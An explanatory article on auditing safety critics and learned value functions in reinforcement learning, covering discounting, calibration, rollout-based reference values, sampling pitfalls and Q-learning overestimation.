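# Auditing learned value functions for safety: how to tell a faithful estimate from a confident but wrong one

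## What a learned value function claims about safety

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At every time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, the pieces on a board, or the words a language model has written so far. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Many such systems also learn a value function, which predicts how the rest of the run will go from a given state under a given policy.

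A learned value function can predict accidents as well as success. Other software then uses those predictions to block an action, choose a safer route or penalise risky behaviour during training. That software usually has no independent measure of the danger, so if the value function estimates the chance of a fall at one in a thousand when the true chance is one in two, the error may go undetected. An audit compares the predictions with what happens when the policy runs.

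### Returns, values and critics

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Usually each further step shrinks a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. One run of the policy from a chosen state, until the episode ends or a time limit arrives, is a rollout. Rollouts from the same state can produce different returns, because the environment or the policy may involve chance, so a value function predicts their average. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

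$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A companion function gives the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s, a_t = a\right]$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. With $Q$ one can compare actions in the same state, which is what most decisions need. Outside small problems nobody can compute either function exactly, and a neural network, the critic, approximates it. The obvious check is to run the policy from $s$ many times and average the returns. With enough independent rollouts that average can serve as a reference value, the standard against which an auditor holds the critic's number.

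### What a safety critic predicts

A safety critic predicts some form of unsafe outcome instead of reward. Two safety critics may predict different forms, even if their outputs are on the same scale.

The oldest approach replaces the reward with a cost $c$, such as 1 for every step in collision, and predicts the expected discounted cost, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{t+k}\right]$. This value depends on how bad violations are and how often they recur. Because it is an average, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cost of 100 counts the same as a certain cost of 1. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, similarly object to limits on expected cost because a policy can respect the limit overall and still violate safety at particular states.

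Their alternative is the probability of never failing. If $\tau$ is the time of the first violation, the quantity is $\mathbb{P}(\tau = \infty)$, and one minus it is the probability of ever failing. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic for failure probability with the recursion

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

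in which $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The sum stops at the first failure. A dropped cup and a fall down the stairs count alike if both carry the failure label.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is at least as large as the probability of failure, meaning at least one unsafe step. A limit on expected cost therefore also limits failure probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this kind to turn a limit on cumulative cost into a limit on failure probability, up to a gap that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. However, a low failure probability does not guarantee a low expected cost. A policy that enters the unsafe region in one run out of a thousand, and then spends 500 steps there, has a failure probability of 0.001 and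 an expected cost of 0.5.

A safety critic may also predict the worst safety margin along the trajectory. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, start from a signal $\ell(x)$ that is positive when state $x$ violates a constraint and negative when there is room to spare, and define

$$V^\pi(x_t) = \sup_{k \ge t} \ell(x_k)$$

the highest value the signal ever takes from time $t$ on. The sign tells whether a violation lies ahead, the size how near the system comes to one. The states with a value of zero or less form the safe set. (The idea comes from reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can end up in.) As written, the formula presumes a single future for each state. Where chance plays a part, someone has to decide whether the critic should predict the average worst margin, the worst conceivable one, or something in between.

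Finally, a critic can predict the whole return distribution, of which the value is only the mean. A user who worries about bad outcomes then looks at the tail, the part that holds the rare extremes, often through the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. This is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a share $u$ of outcomes does not exceed. Suppose a policy earns 100 in 95 percent of runs and loses 200 in the rest. The mean is 85. The worst tenth consists half of losses and half of ordinary runs, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is −50. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, add a warning about where one measures it: the worst 10 percent of futures from a later state need not belong to the worst 10 percent from the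 start. A state that only lucky runs reach has a worst tenth of its own, and none of it may matter to the episode as a whole.

### Who acts on the numbers

Safety filters use learned value functions most directly. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of any action to zero when its predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead uses a filter that makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the critic's safety constraint.

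Constrained training uses the critic earlier, while the policy is still being learned. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) subtracts from each reward a penalty proportional to the predicted danger of the next state, so errors in the critic distort what the policy learns to avoid. Risk-sensitive planners choose actions by CVaR or a similar measure, and *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) lists autonomous driving among the fields where people monitor predicted distributions as safety signals. Some methods for training language models also use a critic to predict the reward that a partly written answer will earn, then reinforce the words that lead to a better result than predicted.

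### Two ways to train a critic

One way to train the network is to run the policy to the end of an episode, record the return, and fit the network to it by regression. These targets are correct on average, but they are noisy and available only after the episode ends.

The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the target for a state includes the critic's own prediction for the next state. For rewards, the target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. For the undiscounted worst margin, it is $\max\{\ell(x_t), V(x_{t+1})\}$. The Bellman error is the gap between the critic's current prediction and this target. Bootstrapping is popular because it works on short pieces of experience and while the system is operating, but the critic's errors carry over into the targets. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that with neural networks such errors may spread from state to state and make learning slow or unstable.

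Using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the states that led to a balance violation each critic had classified as safe. On flat ground, the share was 0.09 percent for a critic that regressed on full rollouts and 49 percent for one that bootstrapped one step at a time with a discount. On rough terrain, the figures were 2.7 and 60 percent. Part of the gap arises because every critic had only 2,000 training steps, and one-step bootstrapping carries information about a fall back only one time step per update. The regression critic also had an advantage that the researchers call unrealistic, because each episode contained one disturbance and ran long enough to show how it ended. Their own method, which looks many steps ahead before it bootstraps, cut the flat-ground share to 0.21 percent. Bootstrapping therefore does not by itself make a safety critic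 unreliable, but a one-step version with little training can classify about half of the states that lead to a violation as safe.

### Right answers to the wrong question

Every value depends on a policy, an environment, a horizon and a discount. Changing any of these can change the true value, so an accurate critic can still mislead a user who assumes different ones.

A learned value function's safety estimate depends on the policy that will choose later actions. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that a critic trained on all the data from a learning run would reflect the early, nearly random behaviour as well as the later, competent behaviour. It would then rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless actions had followed it in the data. They instead trained their critic to evaluate the policy constrained by the critic's own filter, because that policy would be the one running. If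 a user later removes or replaces the filter, the critic's estimates no longer apply to the resulting system.

The accuracy of a learned value function also depends on the environment. When Chen and colleagues applied critics from simulation to recordings of a physical G1 on flat ground, the share of doomed states that the regression critic classified as safe rose from 0.09 to about 20 percent. The horizon also limits the safety claim, since a critic that predicts safety over the next $H$ steps makes no prediction about step $H+1$.

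The discount is easier to overlook because it sits inside the training code, but its effect can be large. Simsir and colleagues show that a discounted critic of first failures converges to $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the first failure and runs without failure count as zero. If failure is certain but 200 steps away, the correct output with $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. A state with a 13 percent chance of failing immediately and no danger afterwards gets the same value. They note that a small value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or only that it is far off.

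| Steps until a certain failure | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | below one in a billion | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 500 | practically zero | 0.007 | 0.61 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps gets a value of about 0.13, even though a robot that picks 50 actions a second would reach it in four seconds. A filter that blocks actions above 0.2 would not block anything until 160 steps before the failure. That may be fine if the robot can recover within 160 steps, but the filter is useless if the last chance to avoid the failure came earlier. Li and colleagues interpret discounting by 0.99 as ending the episode at random with a probability of 1 percent at every step, which happens after about 100 steps on average. The 0.13 is then exactly the probability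 that the failure happens before this random end, which few users of a safety monitor would think to ask for.

With the worst margin, discounting can even flip the verdict. The discounted rule that Chen and colleagues used as their baseline is

$$V(x_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t) + \gamma \max\{\ell(x_t), V(x_{t+1})\}$$

Suppose the signal stays at a safe −0.5 for 200 steps and then jumps to +1, a clear violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the exact solution, which has no learning error, is about −0.3 at the start. This is inside the safe set, and the value turns positive only 109 steps before the violation.

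An auditor therefore has to decide what the estimate should be compared with before calling it an error. The 0.13 matches the discounted outcomes exactly. It looks badly wrong next to the raw failure frequency of 100 percent only if someone misreads it as the probability of ever failing.

### Chance and ignorance

The future of a state can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons. The environment may be random, as with the next piece in a game of Tetris. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it. There may also be too little data to determine how the environment behaves. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulates. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin, where the spread of heads and tails is aleatoric and doubt about whether the coin is fair is epistemic.

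Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the distinction between variation in returns and uncertainty about their mean. If the environment's transition probabilities $p$ are fixed, the return is random but its mean $v^{\pi,p}(s)$ is a fixed number. If the transition probabilities are unknown and treated as a random quantity $P$, the mean is also random, written $V^\pi(s) = v^{\pi,P}(s)$. The spread in $V^\pi$ reflects how little one has learned about the environment, while the spread in returns describes the environment itself.

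A trained critic can mix the environment's randomness with its own uncertainty from limited data, which makes it harder to audit. Many distributional critics represent the return by a set of quantiles, and *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased measure of the environment's randomness unless the data has already determined the network's parameters. A wide predicted distribution may therefore mean that a state is dangerous or only that it is unfamiliar. Returns from rollouts starting in that state vary only because of randomness in the environment and the policy, so comparing them with the prediction can expose the mixture, but it can't show what the critic would have predicted with more data.

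### Confident but wrong

A single number has no error bar, so an estimate is called confident here when it is extreme, meaning near 0 or 1 for a probability or deep inside the safe set for a margin. The software that uses the estimate has no basis for treating an extreme value as borderline. A confident estimate is wrong when it lies far from the reference value computed for the same policy, environment, horizon and discount. Predicting 0.45 when the true value is 0.6 is an ordinary error, but predicting 0.001 when the true value is 0.5 is a confident error that a safety filter is likely to miss.

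The direction of the error also matters. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores cautiously. Predictions above the reference are therefore expected, though they reduce performance somewhat, and an auditor should worry about predictions below it.

A critic's confidence in a predicted return distribution lies in the distribution's shape, so the prediction is confident but wrong when it is narrow, or has some other specific shape, that sampled returns contradict. For the earlier policy that earns 100 or loses 200, a critic that predicts returns packed tightly around 85 has the right mean but misses the disaster entirely. A critic may also predict a heavy tail for one action and none for another when rollouts show no difference between them, and a cautious planner then gives up reward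 to avoid a risk that does not exist. Prasad points out that approximation error, bootstrapping and noise in training can all produce a spread that is a valid probability distribution but corresponds to nothing in the outcomes.

When a value function is judged over many states instead of one, two properties matter: calibration and resolution. Calibration means that predictions match true returns on average. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a strong form, in which the average true return among states with the same predicted value equals that prediction. Resolution is how well the predictions separate states whose true values differ. Both terms come from evaluating probability forecasts, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends them to forecasts of other quantities, such as an expected return.

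Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, treats learning the value function as equivalent to learning a calibrated predictor of eventual success. That holds for the predictor with the smallest possible squared error, but not for every calibrated predictor. As *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes, a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common states, of which 900 never lead to failure and 100 lead to it half the time. A critic that predicts a 0.05 chance of failure in every state is calibrated. But a filter that blocks anything above 0.1 would let all 1,000 through, including the 100 where the true chance of failure is ten times the prediction.

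## Measuring the true value with repeated rollouts

An auditor with a simulator can obtain a reference value by restarting the system in the same state many times. However, several common mistakes produce a value that looks precise but is wrong.

### The restart procedure

For one state and one action, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose the state.
2. Save a complete copy of the simulator in that state, called a snapshot.
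3. Load the snapshot and give the simulator's random number generator a new seed.
4. Force the action under audit. (To check $V$ instead of $Q$, let the policy choose.)
5. Follow the audited policy until the episode ends or a step limit arrives.
6. Record the return, using the rewards or costs and the discount that the critic is supposed to predict.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times and average the returns.

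Prasad used repeated rollouts to measure true values for agents that play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. At each audited state, he took the two actions with the highest predicted means and ran 2,000 rollouts of up to 1,000 steps for each. The project used 9.6 million rollouts from 2,450 states, and the computing time cost less than $9.

A language model that works alone is even easier to restart, because the state is the text so far and the auditor only has to sample new continuations. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), a study of critics in language-model training, writes the resulting estimate as

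$$\widehat{V}^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}$$

where $G^{(k)}$ is the return of the $k$-th continuation. If the return is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, this is the share of continuations that succeed. An agent that edits files or changes network settings needs a snapshot of those as well.

It is worth checking that the restored state matches the saved one. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, audited critics that choose among candidate actions for simulated robots in mazes. He restored a humanoid from its recorded joint positions and velocities and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded observation to numerical precision. With a physical robot, someone has to recreate the starting position, so the match is only approximate and far fewer repetitions are possible.

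### How many rollouts a state needs

The average of $n$ independent rollouts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1 and has probability $p$, this becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Rollouts | Standard error, $p = 0.5$ | Standard error, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
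| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Suppose the true success probability is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.35. With 20 rollouts, the interval is roughly ±0.22, and the auditor will often have no grounds to reject the prediction. With 256, it is ±0.06 and the error is clear. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Returns on a wider scale need more rollouts. In one Breakout state that Prasad audited, the standard deviation was about 2.3, so even 2,000 rollouts leave a standard error of 0.05.

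The standard error formula is unreliable when all the outcomes agree. If all 20 rollouts succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, but a state that fails one time in twenty would still produce 20 successes 36 percent of the time. The formula therefore cannot show how many rollouts are needed to detect a rare failure.

Repeated rollouts can take too much compute to be practical for language-model agents. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) considered using restarts to value the actions of an agent that repairs computer networks. The researchers resumed the agent four times from each selected state. Of 102 states that preceded an action, 85 had an estimated value of 0 and 16 had an estimated value of 1. These extreme values may be right, but four attempts are weak evidence, since an agent with a 10 percent chance of success fails four times in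 a row about 66 percent of the time. Valuing every action in 30 recorded runs would have taken 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU hours, or about three minutes per episode.

An auditor on a budget may want to spend more rollouts where they are most informative. *FOCUS* (2026) does this while training critics for language-model agents. It blends the critic's prediction, which counts as $\kappa$ imaginary rollouts, with $N$ real ones. If the critic's squared error is $e^2$ and the variance of the outcomes is $\sigma^2$, the blend has a mean squared error of

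$$\text{MSE}(N) = \frac{\kappa^2 e^2 + N\sigma^2}{(\kappa+N)^2}$$

and the next rollout goes to the state where it should reduce this error most. Take $\kappa = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Where the critic is off by 0.4, one rollout lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.11. Where the critic is off by 0.05, the same rollout raises it from 0.0025 to 0.012, because a single noisy outcome is worse than a good prediction. The blend is sensible for training. In an audit it would pull the reference towards the very prediction under examination, so the auditor should use the plain average of the rollouts, even if a rule of this kind has decided how many to run.

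### One recorded return per state

Most logs contain each state once, with the one return that followed, so the reference value has $n = 1$. If a critic predicts a 5 percent chance of failure and the recorded run fails, the prediction may still be right, because one in twenty such runs should fail.

Single returns also make critics look worse than they are. The expected squared gap between a prediction and its reference value is the critic's squared error plus $\sigma^2/n$. For a state with a success probability of 0.5, $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.25 with one return, 0.0125 with 20 and about 0.001 with 256. Even a perfect critic would therefore have a mean squared gap of 0.25 against single recorded returns from such states.

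A critic's average accuracy over a group of states can be checked with one rollout per state. If the critic predicts a 0.05 chance of failure in each of 2,000 independently sampled states, about 100 of the rollouts should end in failure, and 200 failures would show that the critic underestimates the group's failure rate. For a fixed number of rollouts, sampling many states once estimates the average error more precisely than sampling a few states many times. Suppose the critic's true error varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.2, outcomes within a state have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the budget is 2,000 rollouts. One rollout from each of 2,000 states estimates the average error with a standard error of 0.012. A hundred rollouts from each of 20 states give a standard error of 0.046, because 20 states are a small sample of the places where the critic might be wrong. However,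 one rollout per state cannot identify any single state as mispredicted, and errors in opposite directions within a group cancel.

In his audit, Singh ran only five rollouts per action. That is far too few to estimate the value of one action in one state, but he wanted to measure the average difference between critics. In the simplest maze, with 102 starting states, the 95 percent intervals were only ±0.004 to ±0.006. In a maze with a four-legged robot, they were ±0.025 or more, which exceeds the 0.012 he had set as the smallest effect of interest. He therefore reports that he failed to find a difference there, without concluding that none exists.

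### Copied randomness

A simulator's random numbers come from a generator whose internal state determines every number that follows. Copying the simulator usually copies that state too, so all 2,000 rollouts will be identical unless the auditor gives each copy a different seed.

Prasad's first audit had this fault. Every reference distribution collapsed to a single value, so all the risk the critics predicted appeared to be an artifact. There was no error message, and he noticed the fault only because a game in which objects appear at random was behaving deterministically. The corrected audit also refuted many of the strongest risk predictions, so the faulty result had not looked implausible.

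A plain mean is affected just as seriously. In a state with a success probability of 0.5, cloned rollouts either all succeed or all fail. The reference is then exactly 0 or 1 with an apparent standard error of zero, so a critic that correctly predicts 0.5 appears to be wrong by 0.5 with no uncertainty. A quick safeguard is to run a few dozen rollouts from a state where chance is known to affect the return and confirm that the returns differ. If the policy uses a separate random number generator, that generator also needs a new seed.

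Sharing some randomness between actions is useful, though. When Singh compared several actions from one state, he used the same stream of random numbers for the policy that followed in every action's first rollout, another stream in every second rollout, and so on. The difference between the actions' returns is then less noisy because chance affects them similarly. The repeated rollouts of one action must still differ from each other.

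### Rollouts that end too early

A step limit cuts off whatever reward or cost would have come later. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, stopping after $T$ steps changes the value by at most

$$\left|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi_T(s)\right| \le \sum_{k=T}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{\max} = \frac{\gamma^T r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.000043 and the bound is $0.0043\,r_{\max}$, which is negligible next to the largest possible value of $100\,r_{\max}$. With a discount of 0.999, stopping at 1,000 steps can leave out up to $368\,r_{\max}$ out of a possible $1{,}000\,r_{\max}$. Without a discount, the formula gives no bound, and the auditor has to know how long episodes can last. If only one event matters, such as the first failure, and it is scored as 1, the bound is $\gamma^T$.

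For undiscounted success probabilities, the usual mistake is to score a run that hit the limit as a failure. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, describe the problem in robotics, where a policy may drop an object and keep trying until someone stops the episode. In recorded data these episodes look the same as hopeless ones, and the estimated values are too low. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports an experiment on 100 runs in which a language-model agent had used up its steps on a question-answering task. The researchers resumed each run up to ten times. The estimated chance of eventual success varied among the 87 runs with at least five usable continuations, so no single label fits them all.

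With a safety critic the bias goes the other way. A run that reaches the limit without an accident usually counts as safe, so the reference understates the danger and can make an overconfident critic look accurate. Recording such runs as unresolved is better. If 5 rollouts out of 100 fail, 80 finish safely and 15 hit the limit, the observed failure rate lies between 0.05 and 0.20, before allowing for sampling error. Narrowing that range requires longer rollouts rather than more of them.

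Sometimes the turn limit is part of the task. The network-repair study defines a state's value as the chance of a repair within the remaining turns, so running out of turns counts as a failure. A restart must therefore restore the number of turns left as well as the network, because an agent restarted with the full number of turns would be solving an easier problem.

### Rollouts under a different policy

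Even omitting the deployed safety filter or changing a language model's sampling settings makes the reference value that of a different policy.

A bigger mismatch arises when the real policy is too slow for repeated rollouts. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to play two puzzle games, 2048 and Sokoban. Their model needed 3 to 6 seconds per move, so a 300-move game of 2048 would take 15 to 30 minutes. A policy that moves at random finished more than 1,000 rollouts in under 3 seconds, so they used it to estimate values instead.

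This helped in training, raising the average score in 2048 from about 3,335 to 4,504 on top of an earlier round of supervised training. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, random play rarely succeeds, and the estimated values of different actions became nearly equal. Ten random rollouts per estimate gave better training results than 100 or 1,000, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the larger averages diluting the rare successes. Extra rollouts make the estimate of the random policy's value more precise, but they don't reduce the gap between that value and the trained policy's.

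In an audit, this gap can make the measured value too low or too high. A competent robot may safely cross a narrow beam where a random policy falls off at once, so a correct critic would seem far too optimistic. A random policy that starts in a parked car may never reach the motorway where the real policy has its accidents, so its rollouts would overestimate the real policy's value.

Small differences also add up. If two policies choose different actions with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, their chances of failing within $T$ steps can differ by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this is 0.63. The real difference may be much smaller, but finding out requires rollouts of the audited policy, and twenty of those are more informative than a thousand rollouts of a convenient substitute.

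### One observation, several hidden states

A snapshot contains the simulator's full state, including facts that the critic's input leaves out, such as the order of a shuffled deck or the friction of a floor. Reseeding the random number generator does not reshuffle a deck whose order is already set.

Suppose two hidden situations are equally common and give the critic the same observation. The chance of failure is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, so the right prediction from that observation is 0.5. Rollouts from a single snapshot give either 0.9 or 0.1, and the auditor would fault the critic for an error of 0.4 that no predictor with the same input could avoid. The missing information may well be a safety problem, but fixing it takes a better sensor or a longer memory. Retraining the critic on the same input won't help.

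Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, describes the correct way to restart the simulator. For every rollout, the auditor draws a new hidden state from the belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history of observations and actions, and then continues as usual. An exact draw is often infeasible in complex simulators. The obvious method, rerunning the simulator and keeping only the runs that match the observed history, needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of the history.

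An approximate sampler leads to a bounded error. If $b$ is the approximation and $b^*$ the true belief state, the reference value for a history $h$ is off by at most

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(b(\cdot \mid h),\, b^*(\cdot \mid h)\big)\cdot V_{\max}$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. For a success probability $V_{\max}$ is 1, so a distance of 0.1 can move the reference by up to 0.1. Jiang also shows that a sampler can predict the next observation perfectly and still ruin the rollout. If the next observation happens to carry no information about the hidden state, any guess at the hidden state predicts it equally well, but a wrong guess stays in the simulator and distorts everything later. Testing the sampler one observation ahead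 is therefore not enough.

In *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, Zhou (2026) uses restarts of this kind to train models of partly hidden environments. Zhou computes the belief state exactly where possible and otherwise uses a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at the hidden state and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. Zhou never restarts from the real hidden state of the recorded run. Each test used 100 rollouts, and the tests took roughly 500 million simulator steps per environment.

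Prasad's solution takes less compute. He stored up to 16 snapshots of each state from different visits and spread the rollouts over them, which samples the hidden situations roughly as often as the agent meets them. The number of snapshots then limits the precision. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, sixteen snapshots leave a standard error of about 0.1 no matter how many rollouts start from each, whereas the usual formula would give 0.011 for 2,000 rollouts. To flag states where the hidden situation matters, he divided the spread of the average returns between snapshots by the total spread of returns. Where this ratio was below 0.25, the observation largely determined the distribution of outcomes, and he reported those states separately.

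### Which states to audit

Even perfect reference values support conclusions only about the kind of states that the auditor sampled.

A random sample of the states the deployed system visits shows how large the critic's errors are in normal use. It contains few states of any rare kind, and few dangerous ones if a filter keeps the system away from danger. Prasad collected 2,000 distinct states while the agent took a random action 5 percent of the time, so the sample also includes some positions the agent would not reach by itself.

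The critic should be tested on states held out from training. It may partly reproduce the returns it saw in training, so good agreement on those states is weak evidence that it generalises. Each episode has to fall entirely on one side of the split, because neighbouring steps are almost identical. Singh chose 1,500 starting states from a validation set before any critic scored them, with 500 each for near, medium and distant goals, so that easy cases could not dominate the sample.

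The auditor can also sort states by the critic's predictions and sample each band separately. For a safety filter, the important band contains the states that the critic rates as very safe, because the filter won't intervene there. Prasad ranked his 2,000 states by how much the critic's predicted risk differed between the two best actions. He audited seven states from each of seven bands, from the top 0.5 percent to the bottom half. This design shows whether large predicted differences are more reliable than small ones. A random sample of 49 states would be poorly suited to this because it would include, on average, only about one state from the top 2 percent.

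Because the audit samples by band, raw averages over the audited states no longer describe normal use. Two of the seven bands cover the top 2 percent of states. If a critic were wrong in all of those states and right everywhere else, it would be wrong in 29 percent of the audited states but only 2 percent of all states. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each band by its true share of states.

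Selecting states by the critic's prediction does not bias the reference value of any one state, because the rollouts come afterwards. But if an auditor selects states because their recorded runs ended in an accident, many will be ordinary states whose runs were unlucky. Counting those accidents in the average would bias the reference values and make the critic look too optimistic. These states are still reasonable to audit, but their reference values have to come from new rollouts.

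## Systematic overestimation and calibration on average

When auditors compare critics with reference values, they find that many of the errors are optimistic. Reward critics tend to predict more reward than the policy earns, and cost critics tend to predict less harm than it causes. One source of both errors is a training step that selects the action with the best estimate and then reuses that estimate without correcting for the selection.

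### Why the largest estimate is too large

Q-learning, a classic algorithm for learning action values, moves its estimate for a state and action towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best-looking next action. Suppose ten actions are available in the next state, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, because the maximum picks out whichever error happens to be most positive. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

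Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a reason why Q-learning often failed with neural networks. For $n$ actions with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, they showed that the target is too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

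With ten actions and a discount factor near 1, this is about $0.82\,\varepsilon$. The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. If the best action's true value exceeds the others by more than the errors can offset, the maximum always selects that action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places, than in games with few good moves.

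Overestimation can occur without random errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers $m$ actions with the same true value and estimation errors that sum to zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whether or not the errors are independent. The paper also fits polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. The maximum over ten such fits was too high almost everywhere, and a more flexible polynomial increased the overestimation between the samples. The bias can therefore persist with a deterministic simulator or a larger network.

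Many robot controllers don't take an explicit maximum over actions, because a separate network (the actor) chooses the action and training adjusts the actor towards actions with high critic estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that a small adjustment like this also produces overestimation. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are not already too low, on average, for the policy that an update with the true values would have produced.

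### How bootstrapping spreads the bias

Once an inflated target has raised the estimate for one state, that estimate enters the targets for the states before it. Suppose every state has ten actions like those in the example, with fresh errors at every update and nothing to average them out. The bias after each round of updates is then

$$b_{k+1} = \gamma\,(b_k + 1.54)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate is 1.5 after one round and 14.6 after ten, and it levels off near 152, although every true value is 0. This is an extreme case because real training averages out some of the noise, but it makes one of Thrun and Schwartz's results less surprising. Their simulated robot received 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision, so no correct value could exceed 1. With one type of network, the learned values were frequently too high by 10 or more.

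Small errors can add up even without a maximum. If $\delta_i$ is the Bellman error that training leaves behind at step $i$, Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic's prediction equals

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{i-t}(r_i - \delta_i)\right]$$

With a discount of 0.99 and a long episode, a leftover error of −0.01 at every step raises the value by about 1.

Raising all values by the same amount would not change which action ranks highest. But van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping also spreads incorrect rankings of actions. A safety filter is more vulnerable because it compares a prediction with a fixed threshold, so even a uniform shift changes what it blocks.

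### Comparisons with actual returns

Comparing predictions with rollouts shows that overestimation happens in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on 49 Atari games. They averaged its value estimates over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps and compared them with the discounted returns that the best learned policy earned from the states it visited. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped when the overestimation set in, but in Pong the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

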